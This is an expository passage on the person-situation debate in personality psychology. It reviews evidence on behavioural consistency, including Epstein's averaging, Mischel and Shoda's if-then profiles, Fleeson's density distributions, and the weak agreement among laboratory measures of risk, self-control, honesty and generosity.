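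### Averaging over days

Seymour Epstein accepted that the correlations between single acts were low, but argued that a single act is a poor measurement. An intelligence test with only one question would be unreliable for the same reason. In 1979 he published four studies that recorded students' feelings and behaviour over many days, using their own diaries, observers' ratings and counts of objective events. He compared the average of the odd days with the average of the even days. The correlation between two single days was often below 0.30, but the correlation between the averages typically rose to 0.80 or more with roughly two weeks of data.

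According to *Consistency Within and Across Situations*, Epstein's averaging also raised the correlations among behaviour, self-reports and ratings by others, which could then exceed the usual 0.30. This matters more than the odd-even comparison. A diary might be reliable merely because the same person, with the same habits of description, fills it in every evening, but that would not as easily explain agreement with other people's ratings.

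Philippe Rushton, Charles Brainerd and Michael Pressley (1983) reinterpreted older research in the same way, with Hartshorne and May as their main example. They argued that Hartshorne and May had drawn the wrong conclusion by concentrating on the correlations of about 0.20 between single tests, when their own combined batteries gave correlations of 0.50 to 0.60. They also argued that psychologists in several other fields had similarly dismissed real relationships after measuring each variable only once.

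This rereading is fair within limits, because Hartshorne and May had combined unlike tests. Epstein's daily averages are more ambiguous. A student's odd and even days contain mostly the same lectures, room-mates and meals, so a two-week average mostly combines repeated occasions of a few situations, like the average of Ben's ten spelling tests. A correlation of 0.80 between two such averages is therefore mainly evidence of temporal stability, which Mischel had never denied. *Temporal Stability and Cross Situational* noted a few years later that there was still too little research on consistency across situations, especially in natural settings.

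### Conscientiousness at Carleton College

Mischel and Philip Peake (1982) observed 63 students at Carleton College in Minnesota using 19 measures of conscientiousness, including how regularly students attended lectures, whether they handed in assignments on time, how neat their rooms were and how thorough their lecture notes were. They repeated most of the measures so that they could average each one over several occasions, as Epstein had recommended, without combining different situations.

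After this averaging, students' scores on the same measure at different times correlated at about 0.65. Their scores on different measures correlated at about 0.13, compared with 0.08 for single observations. Averaging made each habit look much more stable but hardly increased the agreement between habits. Unreliability explains only part of this low agreement, because the standard correction for it, dividing 0.13 by 0.65, gives an estimated correlation of only 0.20 between perfectly measured habits.

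Mischel and Peake used this result to object to averaging across situations. If a researcher wants to know whether students with tidy rooms also attend lectures, a single score that combines the two can't answer the question. Averaging treats differences in a student's behaviour between situations as error, but the dispute was about those differences.

They also had an explanation for why traits seem so obvious. According to *Temporal Stability and Cross Situational*, people see that behaviour is stable over time and come to believe in traits on that basis. At Carleton, students who considered themselves consistently conscientious were more stable over time in the most typical conscientious acts, but no more consistent from one kind of act to another. This conflicted with a well-known 1974 study by Daryl Bem and Andrea Allen, in which people who described themselves as consistently friendly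 were more consistent. The measures of friendliness correlated on average 0.57 for this group and 0.27 for everyone else.

Epstein and others replied that Mischel and Peake should have gone on to combine their 19 measures into one score. By the Spearman-Brown formula, an average correlation of 0.13 gives that score a reliability of 0.74, so it would predict a student's conscientiousness over another 19 measures of the same kind fairly well. Douglas Jackson and Sampo Paunonen (1985) questioned whether the 19 measures belonged together, because room tidiness and lecture attendance may be different traits. Their objection also makes the 0.74 harder to interpret, because an average of 0.13 may conceal a few clusters of closely related habits, such as several kinds of punctuality, with almost no correlation between the clusters.

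Both sides were right about their own correlations. Epstein showed that a person's average over many days is reliable and can predict other averages, but not that a student who is careful in one place is likely to be careful in another. Mischel and Peake showed that even a well-measured habit is a poor predictor of a different one, at least among 63 students at one college. This supports Mischel's factual claim about specific situations, but not his conclusion that broad dispositions are untenable, because a broad but weak disposition would produce weak positive correlations across many situations.

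### When everyone changes but the order holds

Most of these studies compared acts that researchers had grouped under a trait, so low correlations could mean that the grouping was wrong. Funder and Randall Colvin (1991) avoided this problem by measuring the same behaviours in each situation. They filmed 140 undergraduates in several laboratory encounters, most of them with strangers, and had observers rate them on 62 items, such as how loudly they spoke and how reserved they were. They also collected descriptions of how the students behaved in daily life.

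People's rank order on many of the behaviours was consistent across encounters, especially the most similar ones. Consistency also varied with the kind of behaviour. According to the summary in W. W. Norton's chapter, expressive behaviour such as gesturing or talking loudly tends to carry over, while behaviour aimed at a goal, such as trying to impress someone, depends more on the situation. This is plausible, since people adjust what they do to get what they want but pay less attention to how loudly they talk.

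Funder and Colvin also found that students could keep their rank order while the average level of a behaviour changed. This weakens a common inference from social psychology experiments, that a large average difference between conditions proves individual differences don't matter.

This contradicts Mischel and Peake less than it appears to. Speaking loudly to one stranger and then to another involves more similar situations than attending lectures and tidying a room, and nobody had claimed that consistency would be low between near-identical settings. The comparison with daily life is a harder test, but loudness also carries over between situations more easily than conscientiousness does.

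### The philosophers and the virtues

Philosophers took an interest because many of them follow Aristotle in describing moral character in terms of virtues, and expect a virtuous person to act well even when circumstances make it difficult. Aristotle held that the brave person stands firm in the most terrifying crises, and that a good person never does what is hateful and mean.

*Character and Consistency* makes this expectation testable. A person has a trait only if they show the relevant behaviour with a probability markedly above chance in situations that call for it. Some of those situations must make the behaviour difficult, because being sociable at a party where everyone is sociable reveals very little. Doris calls a trait that passes this test "robust".

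He uses "globalism" for the view that people show their traits across widely varying situations, that they show them repeatedly when similar situations recur, and that good traits tend to go together. He accepts a version of the claim about recurring situations and rejects the other two. He instead proposes "local" traits, which may be very narrow. Somebody may help every time one situation arises and never in another that looks much the same. Such a person has many stable dispositions, but not the one people mean by "compassionate".

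Doris's case rests on the mismatch between how reliably people expect an honest or compassionate person to behave and how reliably people behave under systematic observation. It does not require perfect consistency. Much of the evidence comes from Hartshorne and May, Newcomb, and Mischel. His main example in the rest of the book is compassion, for which he draws on experiments like the one with the seminary students.

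The main reply is that this evidence concerns behaviour, and virtue is more than behaviour. John McDowell describes virtue as a sensitivity to what matters in a situation, involving feelings, motives and judgement. On this view, two acts that a psychologist scores as inconsistent may come from the same sound judgement. In 2002, Gopal Sreenivasan made a similar argument against Hartshorne and May, close to Allport's 1937 objection. A child who keeps a stray coin may not regard it as stealing, and somebody who lies to protect a friend may have weighed honesty against loyalty. Defenders add that full virtue is rare, so finding little of it among ordinary schoolchildren is unsurprising.

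*Character and Consistency* anticipates much of this. McDowell himself expects virtue to produce right conduct, so conduct remains relevant even when virtue is explained by how the virtuous person perceives situations. Doris warns that a theory of character becomes untestable if no amount of contrary behaviour could count against it. He grants that a defender can protect perfect virtue from the data by saying it is rare, but observes that philosophers in this tradition often make claims about how people actually are.

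The rarity reply is stronger than Doris allows, because a low correlation between tests cannot rule out a virtuous minority. Suppose that a quarter of children never cheat, and that each of the others cheats half the time, independently on every occasion. The correlation between two single tests is then 0.20, close to the average that Hartshorne and May found. If only five in 100 never cheated, it would be about 0.05. To find such a minority, a researcher has to observe each child many times. Hartshorne and May did so for many of their pupils. Most cheated to a moderate degree, with fewer at either extreme, and no separate group of honest children stood out, though a handful could still have been completely honest.

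High correlations would not have shown that people are virtuous, either. Ana, Ben, Clara and David could rank in the same order in every situation and all be cheats, while the Aristotelian wants to know whether someone will do the right thing when it is hard. The helping experiments are closer to that question, but each person was observed only once. They show that fewer people help when they are in a hurry, but not whether the same person would have helped on both a hurried and an unhurried day.

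### Regular conduct and regular circumstances

Doris thinks people's lives look orderly mainly because their circumstances are orderly. Someone who sees the same colleagues in the same office every day will behave much the same way whether or not he has any broad traits. Friends and family see him in only a few settings, so they may attribute to his character a consistency that comes from those settings.

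Observing people in ordinary life cannot settle whether a lasting difference in behaviour comes from the people or from their circumstances. Two students might be equally inclined to work, but one has a quiet room and the other lives above a bar. Their diaries will show a lasting difference in hours of study, and averaging over more days will make that difference more reliable. If the student above the bar instead chose his room because he prefers company to books, the difference is partly due to his own preferences. A diary that records only hours of study would show the same difference in both cases.

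*Consistency Within and Across Situations* cites a 1985 study of 5,000 middle-aged men by Barry Staw and Jerry Ross, who found that job satisfaction remained stable even when the men changed employer and occupation, so a steady workplace can't explain the stability. But the men had a say in which jobs they moved to, and they were reporting feelings, which may carry over more easily than behaviour.

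Hartshorne and May came closer to a solution by giving children the same opportunities to cheat, so that differences in opportunity could not produce the correlations. But they did not control every other influence on the tests. Rates of cheating varied between school classes, and two tests in the same classroom share its teacher, friendships and view of what counts as cheating. Part of the correlation of 0.52 between their two cheating batteries may therefore reflect differences between classes rather than between individual children.

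## How one person's behaviour varies from moment to moment

Hartshorne and May could rank children on each of their tests, but they could not say how much one child's behaviour changed over an ordinary day. Experience sampling measures this directly. Participants carry a device for a week or more and use it several times a day to report what they are doing or feeling at that moment.

### Wide variation around a stable average

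William Fleeson, in *Toward a Structure- and Process-Integrated Trait as Density Distributions* (2001), applied this method to personality. In three studies, students reported their behaviour five times a day for two to three weeks. The reports covered the Big Five: extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, emotional stability and intellect. Fleeson chose these because, if broad traits exist, they are the best candidates. In a typical study of this kind, participants rate from 1 to 7 how well each trait describes their current behaviour.

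Fleeson calls a person's behaviour at a given moment a state. A student who reports on their behaviour five times a day for two weeks provides 70 states for extraversion. Counting how often each level occurs gives a density distribution, which shows how much of the time the student is quiet, moderately outgoing or very outgoing.

The typical student regularly showed nearly every level of every trait. *Moving Personality Beyond the Person-Situation Debate* adds that behaviour varied as much from one report to the next as happiness and distress did, and that one student's behaviour typically varied more than the students' averages differed from each other. Yet those averages were stable from week to week. Students' average extraversion in one week correlated at about 0.9 with their average in another, and the results for the other traits were similar.

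These findings are compatible. If two single reports by the same student correlate at only 0.20 and a week contains 35 reports, the Spearman-Brown formula gives a correlation of 0.90 between two weekly averages. The share of variance between people is larger in some samples. In *Construal and Contact in Person–Situation Relations* (2026), it ranged from 48 per cent for extraversion to 58 per cent for agreeableness. With shares of that size, averages of about ten reports would correlate at 0.90.

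Fleeson and Patrick Gallagher later combined 15 experience-sampling studies. *How Stable, Really?* summarises the results: people's scores on ordinary personality questionnaires generally predicted their average behaviour, and behaviour related to extraversion and conscientiousness varied especially widely.

People also differ lastingly in how much their behaviour varies. Students whose behaviour ranged more widely in one half of their reports tended to show a wider range in the other half. *Temporal Stability and Cross Situational* found a similar pattern in feelings. People who felt much the same in two different situations were likely to be similarly consistent across two others. However, measuring a person's variability takes more data than measuring their average. Shryock, Condon and Weston studied reports of emotion and found that an average of about 14 observations per person gave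 a correlation of 0.50 between people's averages a year apart. For variability, they put the number of observations needed at 42. The correlation of 0.50 over a year also illustrates that a correlation of 0.9 between two nearby weeks does not show that people will keep their rank for years.

Some of these results could come from how people describe themselves, even if their behaviour were not stable. As with Epstein's diaries, a student's weekly averages could agree because she describes herself in habitual ways, and she could look reliably variable because she tends to choose extreme ratings. The ratings could also exaggerate how much behaviour changes, because a word such as "energetic" describes feelings as well as actions. *Psychometric Evaluation of a Big Five Personality State Scale* noted that nobody had yet established the validity of such scales. Its own tests on 1,041 people were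 encouraging, since the five traits appeared both in differences between people and in changes within them. But showing that the reports describe behaviour correctly requires someone other than the participant to observe it.

### Stable people or stable surroundings

The correlation of 0.9 might only reflect stable surroundings, as Doris suspected of people's orderly lives in general.

*Trait enactments as density distributions* (Fleeson and Law, 2015) tested whether people's average behaviour is stable only because their daily surroundings differ. The study moved experience sampling into the laboratory, where 97 people each attended 20 hour-long sessions in controlled settings and 183 observers rated their behaviour. If surroundings were the only cause, the stable averages should have largely disappeared. But the averages and other features of the distributions remained highly consistent,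 with correlations of about 0.80. The observers' ratings also confirmed that most of the variation lay within individuals, so the wide distributions in the earlier studies were not just a product of how students described themselves.

This is better evidence than any diary can provide that lasting differences in behaviour come from people themselves. Their surroundings could still play a part, since a student who lives above a bar may arrive at every session short of sleep. The result also doesn't show that behaviour in one session predicts behaviour in the next well. If the 0.80 compares averages of ten sessions each, two single sessions would correlate at only about 0.29. All the sessions took place in a laboratory, so the study cannot show whether people who are outgoing there are also outgoing at work or at home.

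Most experience-sampling research has studied students. But Noftle and Fleeson included people aged up to 81, and also observed behaviour in standardised laboratory activities.

### If-then profiles at a summer camp

A wide distribution shows that a person's behaviour changes, but not why. Everybody may be livelier at a party than in a seminar, in which case their rank order could stay the same. Or people may differ in how they respond to parties and seminars. Fleeson found some of both. Students' extraversion varied with the time of day and the number of people present, but more strongly for some students than for others.

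Yuichi Shoda, Walter Mischel and Jack Wright (1994) focused on these individual reactions. In their study at a residential summer camp for children aged 7 to 13, observers recorded each child's behaviour for an average of 167 hours over six weeks.

The researchers first had to decide what counted as a situation. They asked children and staff to say everything they knew about particular children, and noted the conditions people attached to their descriptions, such as "when someone teases him about his glasses". The two features that stood out were whether an encounter was pleasant or unpleasant and whether it involved an adult or another child. They used these to choose five situations: a peer teasing or threatening the child, a peer making a friendly approach, an adult praising the child, an adult giving a warning, and an adult imposing a "time out" from the group's activity.

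The table gives the average correlations Mischel and Shoda report between a child's profile in one set of encounters and the same child's profile in a separate set. The last column covers only teasing, warnings and time outs, which are similar enough that one might expect children to react to all three in much the same way.

| Behaviour | All five situations | Three unpleasant situations |
|---|---|---|
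| Verbal aggression | 0.47 | 0.48 |
| Compliance | 0.41 | 0.45 |
| Whining | 0.28 | 0.08 |
| Friendly or helpful talk | 0.19 | 0.20 |

The figures for aggression and compliance are clearly above zero, the value expected from noise alone, even among the unpleasant situations. The evidence for whining and friendly talk is weaker, and neither figure differs reliably from zero among the unpleasant situations.

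The camp study shows that some of the person-by-task part of the children's scores is stable over time. But its correlations measure these lasting highs and lows only relative to noise, so they don't show whether the children differed more in their profiles or in their overall levels of aggression.

Two people can have the same average but very different profiles. Suppose observers count how often two invented children, Emma and Felix, respond aggressively to ten incidents of teasing and ten warnings in each half of the summer.

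| Situation | Emma, first half | Emma, second half | Felix, first half | Felix, second half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A peer teases | 8 | 7 | 2 | 3 |
| An adult warns | 2 | 3 | 8 | 7 |
| Average | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

A counsellor who knows only the first-half averages will predict five aggressive responses in every box for the second half and be wrong by two each time. Using the profiles will reduce the error to one.

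The difference matters more if circumstances change. Over the whole summer, Emma responds aggressively to 75 per cent of the teasing and 25 per cent of the warnings, and Felix does the reverse. Suppose both children move to a strict school where nine out of ten such encounters are warnings. If their profiles stay the same, Emma will be aggressive in 30 per cent of the encounters and Felix in 70 per cent, a difference that could not be predicted from their identical averages at the camp.

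Real profiles are rarely so tidy, but those of two children at the camp came close. The child who reacted so aggressively to adults' warnings, labelled Child 9 by the researchers, differed from Child 28, who was most aggressive after a friendly approach from a peer and not especially aggressive after a warning.

Mischel and Shoda compare averaging behaviour to studying climate. It is useful to know that San Francisco is generally cooler and wetter than Los Angeles, but a meteorologist who studied only such averages would learn little about what changes the weather. The comparison is fair, but a profile requires observing each child in enough encounters of each type, and few schools or employers can watch anyone for 167 hours. With only a handful of observations, most of an apparent profile may be noise, and the average will often be the safer basis for prediction.

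The camp study has an advantage over diaries because it relied on observation, not on the children's descriptions of themselves. Its main weakness is that both sets of encounters came from the same camp in the same summer. Child 28 may dislike friendly approaches in general, or may have disliked two or three children who kept making them. Only observing the child in another place, with other children, could show which explanation is right. Data from one camp therefore cannot test Mischel and Shoda's expectation that a profile will carry over wherever the same psychological features occur.

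Mischel and Shoda's second piece of evidence comes from the Carleton College students who considered themselves consistently conscientious but were no more consistent across situations than the rest. On reanalysis, these students' profiles had an average stability of nearly 0.5, while the other students' profiles had almost none. Mischel and Shoda suggest that people who feel consistent are noticing their own stable patterns. This would explain why people still feel consistent despite so much contrary evidence, but the result comes from 63 students divided into two groups.

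### Two theories of the same variation

Mischel and Shoda explain the profiles with what they call a cognitive-affective system. It contains five kinds of mental unit:

- encodings, or the categories in which a person interprets people and events
- expectancies and beliefs about what will happen
- affects, meaning feelings and bodily reactions
- goals and values
- competencies and plans for regulating one's own behaviour

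A feature of the situation activates some of these units, which activate or inhibit others until the person acts. When a peer teases Emma, she may interpret it as an attack, feel angry and expect that hitting back will stop it. An adult's warning may make her expect punishment, which restrains her. Felix may take teasing as a game and a warning as an injustice. On this theory, each child has a stable system, and their behaviour changes because different situations activate different parts of it. People also help create the situations they meet, so Felix's reactions may lead adults to warn him more often.

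In *Whole trait theory*, Fleeson and Jayawickreme (2015) divide each Big Five trait into two joined parts. The descriptive part is the density distribution of states. The explanatory part is the set of social-cognitive mechanisms that produce those states, such as goals and interpretations. For example, an extravert might talk a lot at a party because she wants to make friends, but say little in a seminar because she wants to follow the argument.

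The two theories have more in common than the old dispute suggests. In both, people differ lastingly in their average behaviour, each person's behaviour varies widely around that average, and much of this variation reflects how the person interprets and responds to events. The theories also explain this variation by similar mechanisms.

Whole trait theory and Mischel and Shoda's account differ on what best describes a person. Whole trait theory uses a distribution on a broad trait, which shows how often each kind of behaviour occurs but not when. Emma and Felix have the same distribution of aggression, so only the explanatory part of the theory can distinguish them. Mischel and Shoda include when each behaviour occurs in the description itself, but this requires knowing which situations matter to each person.

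Neither theory can yet predict which profile a new person will have. The mechanisms are harder to observe than the behaviour, and a researcher who infers Felix's sense of injustice from his outbursts cannot then use it to explain them. She can test the theory by first measuring how he interprets warnings, then using that measurement to predict his outbursts.

### Strong and weak situations

People can express their differences only when the situation allows it. Situational strength is the degree to which a situation signals that one behaviour is desirable and puts pressure on everyone to follow it. Both cautious and daring drivers stop at a red traffic light. At a yellow light the right response is less clear, and daring drivers are more likely to speed through.

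Mischel argued in the 1970s that a situation is strong when people all interpret it the same way, expect the same response to be appropriate, and have the skill to respond that way, and when it gives them enough incentive to do so. Later researchers distinguished four sources of situational strength in the workplace: clear cues about a person's duties, agreement among those cues, outside limits on the person's freedom to act, and serious consequences.

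At the camp, children barely differed in physical aggression after an adult praised them. Only one child was physically aggressive in that situation all summer, so the researchers could not calculate how stable profiles of physical aggression were across all five situations. This may be because praise gives children no reason to hit anyone, which is different from pressuring them not to. Designers of work simulations face the same difficulty, which they discuss as trait activation.

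Evidence from employment is more systematic. A 2009 meta-analysis by Meyer, Dalal and Bonaccio found that conscientiousness predicted job performance better in occupations where situations were generally weak. The theory predicts this, but occupations differ in many other ways, and a lower correlation with performance does not by itself show that people behaved more alike. The pattern also doesn't hold for every trait. Maaß and Ziegler (2017) found that the strength of situational cues did not change how closely narcissism was related to self-promotion.

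Critics also say that psychologists often assume the effect of strong situations without testing it. If researchers call a situation strong whenever people behave alike in it, they can never find an exception. A direct test would require rating the strength of several situations beforehand, then comparing how much the same people differ from one another in each.

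## Laboratory tasks meant to measure the same trait

Psychologists and economists often measure a trait with a short laboratory task. Everyone gets the same instructions and the same choices, usually for real money, so differences in people's daily circumstances matter much less than in a diary study. If two tasks both measure risk-taking, people who take the most risk in one should also tend to take the most in the other. Researchers have checked this for several traits, and the agreement between tasks is often weak.

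### Risk-taking

In the Balloon Analogue Risk Task, a participant inflates a balloon on a computer screen. Each pump earns her a little money, but the balloon may burst, and then she loses what she has earned on it. She can stop and bank the money at any time. Her score is the number of times she pumps. Other tasks offer lotteries, such as a choice between £4 for certain and a coin toss for £10, and count how often she gambles.

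In *Risk preference shares the psychometric structure of major psychological traits*, Frey, Pedroni and colleagues (2017) had 1,507 adults in Basel and Berlin spend a day completing 39 measures of risk-taking. Twenty-two measures came from questionnaires about attitudes to risk, nine came from behavioural tasks, and eight were participants' reports of their own risky behaviour, such as smoking and gambling. Researchers have since adapted the battery for language models. The table gives the average correlation between two measures of the same kind, for each of the three kinds.

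| | Questionnaires | Behavioural tasks | Reported activities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questionnaires | 0.20 | 0.06 | 0.13 |
| Behavioural tasks | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.03 |
| Reported activities | 0.13 | 0.03 | 0.18 |

The behavioural tasks agreed least, even with one another. Frey and colleagues also ranked all 1,507 people on every measure and averaged each person's ranks. For the behavioural tasks, these averages varied only slightly more than they would have if every ranking had been random.

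They nevertheless found a general factor, a single statistical dimension that accounts for the positive correlations among many measures. Together with seven narrower factors, it explained 31 per cent of the variance. The general factor accounted for 61 per cent of that, or about 19 per cent of the total. Scores on it were also stable, correlating at 0.85 with earlier scores when 109 participants repeated the battery six months later.

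But the general factor explained little or nothing of what people did in the behavioural tasks. When the researchers kept only the measures most closely related to the factors, none of the 13 that remained was behavioural. They found mainly a stable dimension in how people describe their own risk-taking, including the risky activities they report.

Response bias could produce some of this agreement, especially because several of the 22 questionnaire scores come from the same questionnaire. Frey and colleagues doubt that bias explains all of it, and cite a meta-analysis of impulsivity in which people's self-descriptions correlated at about 0.5 with descriptions by others who knew them. Behavioural tasks correlated with those descriptions at only about 0.1.

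### Self-control and the reliability paradox

In the Stroop task, a participant sees the word "red" printed in blue and has to name the colour of the ink. Her score is how much slower she is when the word and the colour conflict than when they match. In the flanker task, she indicates which way an arrow points while the arrows on either side point the other way. Both tasks are supposed to measure how well she can suppress an automatic response. In a discounting task, which measures patience, she might choose between €50 today and €70 in three months.

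In 2011, Angela Duckworth and Margaret Kern published a meta-analysis of 282 samples testing whether measures of self-control agree. *Interference scores have inadequate concurrent and convergent validity* reports that the correlations they found between self-reports and tasks such as the Stroop and flanker ranged from −0.02 to 0.18. *How do trait self-control constructs and discounting relate to each other* found that different measures of discounting also correlated very weakly with one another and with self-control questionnaires, although the questionnaires correlated moderately among themselves.

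A larger set of tasks gave similar results. For *Uncovering the structure of self-regulation through data-driven ontology discovery*, 522 people completed 37 tasks and 22 questionnaires online. *Cognitive tasks, anatomical MRI, and functional MRI data*, a later paper from the same research group, says the group's earlier work showed minimal relation between the tasks and the questionnaires. The questionnaires also predicted real-world outcomes better than the tasks did. *Simple questionnaires outperform behavioral tasks to measure socio-emotional skills in students* studied French pupils at schools in low-income areas. A questionnaire filled in by teachers correlated most strongly with behaviour and school outcomes, although researchers had expected it to be the worst measure. Teachers' opinions of a pupil may also affect some of those outcomes, which would raise the questionnaire's correlation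 with them.

Questionnaire and task results may not match because people report on a questionnaire how they usually behave, while a task measures how well they can do when told to concentrate. A pupil who can ignore misleading words for ten minutes in a quiet room may still put off her homework every evening.

Another reason is that a task can work well as an experiment and still rank people poorly. Craig Hedge, Georgina Powell and Petroc Sumner named this the reliability paradox in 2018. In the Stroop task, almost everyone is slower when the word and the colour conflict, so the effect turns up in nearly every experiment. But if everyone slows down by a similar amount, the differences between people are small, and small measurement errors can change their ranking.

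Suppose that conflicting words slow people down by 80 milliseconds on average. People's true slowing varies around this average with a standard deviation of 15 milliseconds, and the error in each person's score has a standard deviation of 20. With 100 participants, the average is accurate to within about 5 milliseconds, so the effect clearly exists. Yet the reliability of an individual's score is only 15²/(15² + 20²), or 0.36. A second task that measured exactly the same ability with the same reliability would correlate with the first at only 0.36.

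Longer tasks can fix much of this. Four times as many trials would cut the error variance to a quarter and raise the reliability to 0.69. Researchers often use tasks that are too short or too noisy. *The measurement of self-regulation in the Adolescent Brain Cognitive Development (ABCD) Study* describes low reliability as common among behavioural tasks and high reliability as typical of questionnaires.

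### How much can noise explain?

Two tasks may therefore correlate weakly because each is noisy, or because people really do behave differently in them. The standard correction for unreliability helps to separate these explanations. It estimates how strongly two measures would correlate without random error:

corrected correlation = observed correlation / √(reliability of the first × reliability of the second)

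In the risk battery, scores on the same behavioural task correlated at 0.46 on average over six months, so two tasks that measured exactly the same thing should also correlate at about 0.46. Different tasks correlated at 0.08. Correcting for noise raises this to 0.08/√(0.46 × 0.46), or 0.17, but the corrected value would be 1 if noise fully explained the low correlation.

The same figures give rough variance shares for a typical task. The person accounts for 0.08 of the variance, the person-by-task interaction for 0.46 − 0.08 = 0.38, and noise or change over time for the remaining 0.54. The lasting variance specific to a task is almost five times as large as the variance the tasks share.

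These figures are averages over very different tasks, and the reliability estimate comes from only 109 people. The researchers' interval for that estimate ran from 0.29 to 0.63, and those limits would give corrected correlations of 0.28 and 0.13 respectively. However, other research supports the finding that behavioural risk tasks are unstable. *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity*, which covers 358 measures of risk preference, found behavioural measures considerably less stable than questionnaires.

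Some people may also really have become more cautious over the six months, and the correction counts such changes as noise. Because the participants did all the tasks on the same day, this probably makes the estimate of 0.17 too high. Frey and colleagues applied the correction separately to each pair of measures. The correlations rose substantially, but the gap between behavioural tasks and questionnaires remained. The researchers did not fit a new factor model to the corrected figures, because dividing by a low reliability can greatly inflate a correlation.

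There is also some direct evidence of why behaviour varies between tasks. In *The link between cognitive abilities and risk preference depends on measurement*, Olschewski, Rieskamp and Hertwig (2023) analysed two large data sets. People with better working memory and numeracy described themselves as slightly more willing to take risks. In the behavioural tasks, the average correlation between risk taking and these abilities was zero, but the correlation varied widely from task to task, which the researchers attribute to how each task presents its choices. Someone who is good at arithmetic may seem willing to take risks in a task where the gambles are good value and cautious in one where they are poor value. Her scores would be repeatable in both tasks, but they would partly measure arithmetic, however many trials she completed.

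### Honesty

A different problem with the most popular honesty tasks is that researchers often cannot tell who cheated. In the version described in *Beyond attention*, a participant sits alone and rolls a die under a cup 25 times. Before each roll, a computer shows her which half of the numbers will win her £1. She then types in the number she rolled, which nobody checks.

An honest group should report wins on about 50 per cent of rolls. *What Deters Crime?* used a similar task in five countries and found national averages of 56 to 60 per cent, so some people must have lied. But a participant who reports 15 wins in 25 rolls (60 per cent) may have lied about a fifth of her losses or may have been lucky, since about one in five honest people would report at least 15 wins.

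A task like this can show that a group cheated but still rank its members poorly on honesty, so we should expect low correlations with other measures even if honesty is a broad trait. In *What Deters Crime?*, reported wins correlated at only 0.08 with people's own estimates of how likely they were to break the law. The correlation was 0.20 in Germany and 0.26 in the United States, where students accounted for most of it. The correlations in China, Colombia and Portugal were not statistically significant.

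*Rule Following Mitigates Collaborative Cheating and Facilitates the Spreading of Honesty* compared two tasks in the same 65 people. In the first, participants decided 30 times whether to place a ball according to a rule that cost them money. About a week later, they reported die rolls, and higher reports suggested cheating. People who had followed the rule more often reported lower rolls. The correlation was −0.29, about as strong as the average of 0.23 between Hartshorne and May's different deception tests. With 65 people, the 95 per cent interval is wide, from roughly −0.50 to −0.05. The first task also measured obedience to an arbitrary rule, which is not quite the same as honesty.

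Other tasks can identify individual cheats. *How often do you cheat?* (2024) describes the matrix task, in which people solve number puzzles and report how many they got right, and researchers compare the report with the actual result. Ability affects the score, because someone who has solved nearly every puzzle can exaggerate only slightly. *The Role of Cognition in Dishonest Behavior* lists a version of the die task that also identifies individuals and does not depend on ability. Giving tasks of this kind repeatedly to the same people would be a much better test of whether honesty carries over than the classic die roll.

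### Games and gifts

Economists measure generosity and cooperation with games played for real money. In the dictator game, one player receives a sum such as £10 and decides how much to give to an anonymous stranger, who cannot affect the decision. In the public good game, each of four players receives £10 and chooses how much to put into a common fund. The experimenter doubles the fund and divides it equally, so the group earns the most if everybody contributes everything, but each player earns more by keeping the £10.

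Galizzi and Navarro-Martinez (2015), in *On the External Validity of Social-Preference Games*, tested whether such games predict behaviour outside the laboratory. They invited 363 people to three sessions in London in the same week. In the second session, the participants played seven games. In the third, they did an unrelated task, collected their pay in notes and coins, and encountered one of five staged situations on the way out. A man asked for help with two bulky boxes, somebody with a dead battery asked to borrow a phone, or a collector asked for money for a children's charity, an environmental charity or the laboratory.

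Two-thirds of the correlations between decisions in different games were statistically significant. Only one of the 48 correlations between game decisions and behaviour outside the games was significant, fewer than the two or three expected by chance.

However, the staged situations could easily have missed a weak relationship, because each involved only 44 to 73 people. With 50 people, a true correlation of 0.14 would reach statistical significance only about one time in six. Also, 88 per cent of those asked to help with the boxes agreed, which left little room for individual differences. Still, the correlations switched between positive and negative with no apparent pattern, so a strong general relationship is unlikely.

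*On the external validity of social preference games* (Galizzi and Navarro-Martínez, 2019), the published version, adds a meta-analysis of earlier studies. The average correlation between behaviour in a game and behaviour outside the game was 0.14, and 39.7 per cent of the correlations were statistically significant.

In *Bridging the gap between the economics lab and the field*, Wang and Navarro-Martinez (2023) then tried to improve the prediction by making the dictator game more like a real donation. Students in Barcelona played one or two of four versions with about €5. A few days later, a collector on the campus square asked them to give to charity. Some weeks after that, they received an email about volunteering, and the researchers scored how much interest they showed. The table shows how each version correlated with the two later behaviours.

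| Version of the game | Donation on the square | Interest in volunteering |
|---|---|---|
| Share the money with another student | 0.21 | 0.16 |
| Share it with a charity | 0.18 | 0.14 |
| Earn the money first, then share it with a charity | 0.58 | −0.04 |
| Earn it first, then meet a collector face to face | 0.65 | 0.03 |

The researchers made the game a very good predictor of the donation, mostly by having people earn the money. But the final version of the game was almost the same situation as the donation. In both, a woman with a collection bucket approached a student who had just been paid in cash and asked for a donation to charity. The correlation of 0.65 is therefore closer to a measure of how consistently people behave when a situation is repeated than to evidence of broad generosity.

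The changes did not improve the prediction of volunteering. The donation on the square also correlated at only 0.02 with interest in volunteering among 366 people. This may be partly because the volunteering score was crude. More than 60 per cent of the students scored zero, including anyone who never opened the email.

### What happens when researchers combine tasks

The opposite approach is to leave the games abstract and collect more behaviour. In *Increasing the external validity of social preference games by reducing measurement error*, Wang and Navarro-Martinez (2023) had people play three games on seven occasions and recorded their helpful acts over 14 days by asking them to reconstruct each day. Single helpful acts correlated weakly with behaviour in the games, but the correlation rose substantially as the researchers combined more acts and more rounds.

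This correlation is better evidence for a broad disposition than Epstein's comparison of odd and even days, because the games and the daily acts are different kinds of situation. A habit that appears only in the games could not produce it. However, participants reported their own daily acts.

*Do multiple-trial games better reflect prosocial behavior than single-trial games?* found that combining trials helped somewhat in the public good game and most in the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players each earn more by refusing to cooperate, but both earn more if both cooperate than if neither does. Combining several everyday behaviours into one score improved the correlations in both games.

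It also matters whether a researcher adds new games or more versions of an old one. In *Improving the measurement of prosociality through aggregation of game behavior*, Haesevoets, Reinders Folmer and Van Hiel (2022) review one of their studies in which choices in five different games correlated at 0.31 on average. All five games set a player's own interest against the group's. Adding the dictator and ultimatum games, in which players only divide a fixed sum, lowered the average to 0.22. A single game correlated at 0.14 on average with questionnaires about traits such as humility and concern for others, while the five games combined correlated at 0.21. This matches the value calculated from the average correlations: 0.14 × √5/√(1 + 4 × 0.31) = 0.21.

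In another of their studies, people played 16 versions of the Prisoner's Dilemma. The versions correlated at 0.36, which gives the combined score a reliability of 0.90. But the combined score correlated with the personality questionnaires at only 0.22 to 0.30, compared with an average of 0.16 for a single version. This improvement was only slightly larger than the one from combining five different games.

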